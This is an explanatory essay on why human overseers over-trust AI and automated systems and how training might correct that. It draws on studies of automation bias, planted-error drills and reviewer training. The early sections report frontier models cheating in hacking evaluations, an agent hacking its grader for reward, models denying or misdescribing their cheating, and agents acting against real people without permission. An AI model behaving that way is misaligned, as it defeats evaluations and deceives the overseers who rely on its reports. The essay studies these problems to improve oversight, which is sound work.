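A test score covers only what the test measures, though it seems a safer basis for trust than anyone's expectations because it is based on what a model did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which examines tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters, or "flag", by hacking into a simulated computer system. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. It does not take this to mean that the model intended to deceive anyone.

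The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat some of the time, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. For instance, some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked computers outside the task. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones. The institute found the attempts with an AI monitor that may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

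An attempt to cheat does not always succeed, and the institute's staff read the records by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. To their knowledge, none got through. But an evaluator who looked only at whether the model had produced the flag could not tell the two kinds of success apart. How much this matters depends on how hard the task is. Let *s* be the share of tasks that a model can solve as intended, and suppose that it tries to cheat only on the others, succeeding on a share *c* of them. The share of its passes that it earned as intended is

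*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

If *c* is 5% and the model can solve 90% of the tasks, more than 99% of its passes are genuine. If it can solve only 5% of the tasks, about half of its passes come from cheating. A high score on an easy test is therefore fairly good evidence that a model did the work as intended, but a surprising success on a very hard test is much weaker evidence. Evaluators tend to care most about surprising successes, because they suggest that a model can do something new.

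Training can repeat the same mistake many times. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a piece of software had broken into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. The automated grader had checked the result but not how the agent obtained it. This can happen whenever someone builds a grader on the assumption that a correct result comes from doing the task, even if nobody holds a mistaken belief about that particular agent. Training then rewards the model for getting the result another way.

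Asking a model whether it cheated does not reliably reveal cheating. When AISI's researchers asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently admit their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action had been within the rules, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

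On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems during a routine test. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they were capable of. Its staff already knew that models cheat, but that was not enough to predict what these agents would do.

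### What a warning changes

Overseers in most of these cases were landing a plane, measuring a model's abilities or preparing a release when the system diverged. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, instead studied people whose only task was to find out what was wrong with a model. The researchers had trained a language model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the reward models used in training would rate highly, including things that users would not want. For example, it had learned that these reward models gave high ratings to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

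Four teams then investigated the model. They knew to look for concerning behaviour and its cause, but did not know what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model in unusual ways and examining the patterns of activity inside it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

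The result shows that people can uncover a well-hidden divergence when they are looking for one. A warning alone would probably not have enabled the pilots and OpenAI's staff to do as well, since the Asiana trainee had apparently received one about the very feature that failed him, and AISI's staff had written one. The teams in the audit also had tools, time set aside for the search and no other work to do. All four teams knew there was something to find, so something else, most likely their access, must explain why three succeeded and one did not.

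Warnings also differ in how likely they make a fault seem. A pilot who hears that the autothrottle has an exception still correctly expects it to work on nearly every flight, whereas a team in the audit could be practically certain that the model had a problem. Like Hase and Bansal's balanced test, the audit therefore shows whether people can find a fault, but not whether they would have suspected one.

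An experiment could separate these effects by giving some teams the altered model and others an ordinary one, and telling only half of each group that there might be a hidden objective. Teams without the warning would show how often people become suspicious on their own. Teams with an ordinary model would show how often a warning leads people to report an objective that isn't there. Marks and colleagues' audit has no such comparison, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A developer that halted a release for every suspicion would want to know how many were unfounded.

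### Hindsight and the cases nobody reports

Warning signs are easy to pick out once people know how a story ends. According to a sentence Axios quotes from OpenAI's technical report, some early signals, in hindsight, "could have triggered an earlier response". In the company's summary of the report, the same sentence has "should have" instead of "could have". That change implies that staff ought to have acted on the signals, not only that the signals were there. To judge whether staff should have acted, we would need to know what else they saw in June and how many other alerts looked just as serious but turned out to be harmless.

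Flight 214 shows clearly how an outcome can change the way a decision looks. At 500 feet the plane did not meet the airline's conditions for continuing, and the crew should have abandoned the landing. Their decision to continue looks reckless in hindsight, but Lacagnina quotes the investigators as saying that crews continue about 97% of such approaches to landing. Nearly all of those planes land safely, so investigators don't report on what their pilots believed.

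The same selection affects any attempt to blame an accident on a false belief. Other Asiana pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle, and they had not crashed. The misunderstanding may have been necessary for this accident, but it clearly wasn't sufficient, and an investigator who studied only the crash could easily exaggerate how dangerous the belief was. For the same reason, the case can't be used to estimate how often pilots who expect the autothrottle to hold their speed are right. On most approaches they are, and trusting it frees them to attend to other things.

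AISI's study avoids part of this problem because it counted attempts to cheat in all the test runs it examined, not only those that ended badly. But it measured how often models diverged, not what the people running the tests had expected. To estimate how often the correctness assumption misleads an overseer, an organisation would have to record what staff predicted before each run, or how seriously they took each alert at the time, and keep those records for ordinary days as well as disasters. OpenAI's new rules might produce some of this information as a by-product. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Over time, a log of those decisions would show how often they were right to let a run continue.

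## Training and working methods that could correct the error

### Letting people see a system fail

The Asiana trainee had probably heard in class about the exception that later took him by surprise. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared that kind of warning with seeing a system fail. Twenty-four engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid's work by clicking on the system's gauges, but they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

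The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them then trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that got all ten right. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

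| Failure during the test | Error rate, warning only | Error rate, warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most of the students who had only heard the warning did not notice the first missed fault in time. They did almost as well as the other group on the second, so they seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Each group had only about ten students, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Every student received the warning, so the experiment also can't show whether the warning helped a little.

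Seeing the aid miss faults in training did not protect anyone from accepting its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but looked at the gauges no more often while the aid was silent. People apparently learned which function could fail and kept trusting the others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust or distrust automation as a whole, and it means that training has to cover each function separately. For instance, a developer who has caught an agent writing faulty code may still believe its report that the tests passed.

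In a larger experiment, seeing the aid fail early did reduce the number of people who later followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students work with a similar simulation. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%).

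The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their reported trust. Their trust in the aid fell sharply, then slowly recovered as it kept getting diagnoses right. But they still checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who saw no early failure. An overseer can therefore regain trust in a system and keep checking it, at least over a session of a few hours. It is unclear whether the habit would last through months of reliable work.

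These results look more encouraging than *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Both can be true if experience of failure makes the error less common but doesn't eliminate it.

Some of the remaining errors would be hard to prevent by telling people to check more. Eleven students in the 2012 experiment followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not answer correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis had been right, but it was much lower.

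These three students may have seen what they expected. They may also have paid little attention to the reading and inferred the value afterward, like the pilots who "remembered" signs of fire that had not been there. Either way, a log showing that a reviewer opened a file is poor evidence that they took in its contents. A better check would be to ask reviewers to write down the value they found before they compare it with the system's answer.

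### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airports give security screeners regular practice through threat image projection, in which a program adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the program immediately shows whether it was one of the added pictures. If it was, the screener looks at the X-ray image again without the added picture.

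Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also found more of the real items. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images were not too easy. Decisions that affect someone's job need a more reliable score, which took about 200 images per screener on average.

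Planted errors can therefore show which overseers are missing things. The airport study can't show that planting threats makes screeners better, because every screener received them. The screeners got better at detecting the planted threats over the four years, but they may have learned to recognise the pictures. The researchers also warn that a screener who hears that no picture was planted in a bag may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

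A laboratory experiment offers better evidence that planting helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and here only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the 250 ordinary ones or grouped halfway through. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students searched for about a quarter of a second longer before deciding there was no T.

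But when participants had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew people's attention to similar shapes and did not make them inspect more of the display. If the same holds for reviewing text, planting invented court cases in a chatbot's research would help lawyers catch cases the chatbot had invented, but might do little to help them notice when it had misdescribed real ones.

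Planting too many errors can also make people suspicious of everything. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers searched images for blurred discs that imitated tumours. Discs appeared in 4% of the test images, but the researchers added more images with discs, which raised the share to 44% of all the images the volunteers saw. The volunteers made more correct detections and more false alarms than under a system in which two people read each image and no images were added. They had become more willing to report a tumour without getting better at recognising one.

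Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, separates these two changes. It measures how well a person tells targets from everything else as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of targets they report, *F* is the share of other items they wrongly report, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of an AI's errors and wrongly questions 5% of its correct outputs, which gives a *d′* of about 1.6. After training full of errors, she catches 75% and questions 17%. Her *d′* is the same, so she has only lowered her threshold for raising an alarm.

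If the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, she now catches 15 instead of 10, but her false alarms rise from about 50 to more than 160. That may be worthwhile for a hospital but not for a company checking product descriptions.

Chen and Howe mention two studies of professionals, one of cervical cancer screeners and one of baggage screeners, in which short bursts of frequent targets improved *d′* as well, so the effect isn't inevitable. They add that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so a single session at the start of the day might not help much by the afternoon.

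### Practice in predicting errors

Seeing errors can make people check more without teaching them where to look. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could learn where to look by practising predictions. The study used 280 online workers and an early model that answered questions about pictures. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different pictures. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

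Some workers received feedback after every prediction during the first 50 pictures. The scores below come from the last 50, when nobody received feedback.

| What workers predicted | Score from a simple rule | Without earlier feedback | With earlier feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would be right | 58% (always say "right") | 63% | 76% |
| The model's exact answer | 31% (always give its commonest answer to that question) | 21% | 51% |

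Workers without feedback did barely better than the 58% they would have scored by always assuming the model was correct. By the same kind of calculation as for Hase and Bansal's students, workers foresaw at least 42% of the model's errors with feedback and at least 10% without it. Both figures are minimums, so the exact improvement is uncertain.

Workers could learn this quickly because the model's answers followed simple patterns. The model usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, and when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour in the picture. The exact-answer task mostly tested whether workers had learned such patterns. The researchers had paired each question with random pictures, and most of these pairings made no sense, so there was often no correct answer for workers to assume.

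Chandrasekaran and colleagues also showed some workers how confident the model was, or which parts of the picture and question had influenced it. None of these explanations significantly improved workers' predictions, whether or not they also received feedback. For this model, seeing its actual answers helped workers more than the explanations did.

The training was very narrow, since people only had to predict answers to questions they had practised. Newer models make fewer errors and have less obvious habits, so 50 examples would teach people less about them. People who get better at predicting a model may also not get better at checking it, as in the experiments on apartment prices, so trainers should test both skills.

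### Telling people where a system fails

A developer who knows a system's weaknesses could describe them to its users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 online workers, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the AI's answers plus a note whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly. A note might say that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item.

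The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could control its mistakes. Each person saw 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items and on three of the ten from the types it was weak on. Participants heard that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw.

People who had the AI and the notes did better than people working alone on the hotel reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, which people already classified well without help. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any task than that of people who had the AI without the notes. The notes helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People working alone could tell them apart fairly well, and people who saw only the AI's answers did worse. People who also had the notes did better than those who saw only the answers.

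The hotel reviews produced a stranger result. A review could only be real or fake, so a note that the AI was 20% accurate gave a strong reason to choose the opposite answer. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten marked reviews and accepted it on the other 20 would have been right on

7 + 19 = 26 of 30, or 87%

Yet the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the marked reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Working alone, people judged only 56% of the reviews correctly, so they may have had little confidence in their own answers. Such an overseer no longer assumes the AI is correct but still can't correct the error. The note would also need to include an instruction, such as "choose the opposite answer" or "ask a colleague".

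Much of the benefit on the hotel reviews came from the unmarked ones, where people followed the AI more and were usually right to do so. This works well if the developer has found all the important weaknesses, but the same habit will lead people to accept errors caused by any weakness missing from the notes.

Examples may help fill such gaps. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Mozannar and colleagues that finds groups of similar cases around a model's failures and uses them to teach people how the model behaves. A note gives people a rule that is easy to remember, but someone must first notice the pattern and put it into words. Teaching by example doesn't require this step, but trainees have to work out what the examples have in common. Bansal and colleagues' game suggests that people will manage this when the error boundary is simple but struggle when it is complex.

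### Deciding before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend it for people who supervise agents, both to stop them from being drawn towards the first answer they see and to leave a record of what they thought. Their position paper reports no trial of the method, and answering first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment.

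Answering first does make any disagreement visible, however, and an organisation can decide in advance how to handle it. Chen and Howe describe a breast-screening service in the Australian state of Victoria where two radiologists read each mammogram separately and a third reads it if they disagree. A hospital could do the same when a doctor and an AI disagree, so that the doctor doesn't have to choose between doubting herself and overruling the machine. Counting the disagreements would also help reveal a breakdown like the one in the heart-sound experiment.

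Committing to an answer is harder when the output is a whole program. A reviewer can't write the program first, but she can write down a few results it must produce. In the study of silent defects, for example, a charge and an equal refund must total zero.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers a short question at important moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This addresses the correctness assumption almost directly. If Summer Yue had answered "that it will wait for my permission", she would have had something specific to test before connecting the agent to her real inbox. But people who see the same question 50 times a day may stop thinking about it, as they do with approval requests.

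Several of the paper's other proposals concern the people doing the work. Organisations could give reviewers breaks, have them regularly do the task without AI so that they keep their skills, and make sure that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and treat a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a rest or more training. (With code, someone would have to make certain that the planted errors came out again before anyone used it.)

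Measurements of reviewers can be hard to interpret because, as in the records of real coding sessions, fewer objections may mean a careless reviewer or a better agent. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer times her could leave the window open longer. The paper also cites early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which gives companies a reason to leave these features out.

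### A worked training exercise

The experiments suggest an exercise that would train prediction and show what the trainee has learned. Suppose Dana reviews the work of a model that reads suppliers' invoices and reports how much the company owes. The model gets 90% of the invoices right, and most of its errors come from ignoring credits for returned goods.

For each practice invoice, Dana works out the total herself and writes it down, then predicts the total the model will give. She then sees the model's total and the correct one. For example, on an invoice for $1,000 with a $100 credit, the correct total is $900, but the model gives $1,000. Dana's own total and her prediction determine what she needs to learn.

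| Dana's own total | Her prediction for the model | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | $900 | She knew the answer and expected the model to get it right |
| $900 | $1,000 | She foresaw the error |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | She overlooked the credit too, and matched the model by accident |

In the last case Dana needs a lesson about invoices, because her prediction doesn't show whether she understands the model. The trainer should therefore score her predictions only on invoices she got right herself.

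The practice set should contain more errors than usual, perhaps 30 in 100, so that Dana sees enough of them to notice a pattern. It should also include errors from each of the model's tasks. If the model also looks for duplicate invoices, practice with wrong totals probably won't teach her to question it when it finds no duplicates. The trainer should tell her the real error rate and test her at that rate, with new invoices and no feedback. Otherwise she may keep expecting errors in about a third of invoices.

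The table gives invented results for two tests of 200 invoices, all of which Dana totalled correctly. The bottom row shows what would happen after a model update.

| Test | Correct outputs predicted | Errors predicted | Overall score | Always-correct baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 176 of 180 (98%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 89% | 90% |
| After training | 171 of 180 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 92.5% | 90% |
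| After an update, without retraining | 167 of 190 (88%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 83.5% | 95% |

After a day's training, Dana foresees 14 of the 20 errors instead of two and raises five more false alarms, though her overall score rises by only 3.5 points. If training had merely made her suspicious, the share of correct outputs she predicted would have fallen much further. The estimate is still rough, because someone who foresees 14 of 20 errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. A company would learn more by pooling the results of many trainees and comparing them with those of colleagues who had done the same number of invoices without predictions or feedback.

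In the bottom row, the developer has fixed the problem with credits, but the new version gets ten invoices in foreign currencies wrong. Dana still expects errors on the same 23 invoices. All 23 are now false alarms, and she predicts none of the new errors. Although the model is more accurate than before, she now predicts its errors less well than someone who knows nothing about it.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that developers retest each new version and publish updated descriptions with it. Dana could repeat a short version of the exercise after every update. If a supplier changes its model without telling customers, the company might still notice by running a few test invoices with known totals each week.

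The exercise combines steps that researchers have mostly tested separately, so it would need its own trial. The trial should mainly measure how many errors trainees catch in their normal work, because better predictions are of little use if trainees don't act on them. Even after training, Dana fails to predict six of the 20 errors, so she would still need to check some of the invoices that look safe.

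### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it requires the overseer to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it.

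The experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. In the spacecraft simulation, most of the students who had only heard a warning still overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. But that warning was about the machine, while Article 14 concerns people's awareness of their own tendency to rely on it. A person might respond differently to "you will be inclined to believe this" than to "this may be wrong". Researchers could test this by giving one group the first message, another group the second and a third group neither, then counting the errors each group catches.

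*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends measures beyond a reminder, including training reviewers with cases that the trainers know to be wrong and making sure that reviewers don't damage their careers by overriding the system when their employer wants fast work. The experiments with the spacecraft simulation provide some support for the training. Protecting reviewers' careers matters because even a reviewer who has learned exactly where a model fails will approve its output if checking it means missing her daily target.
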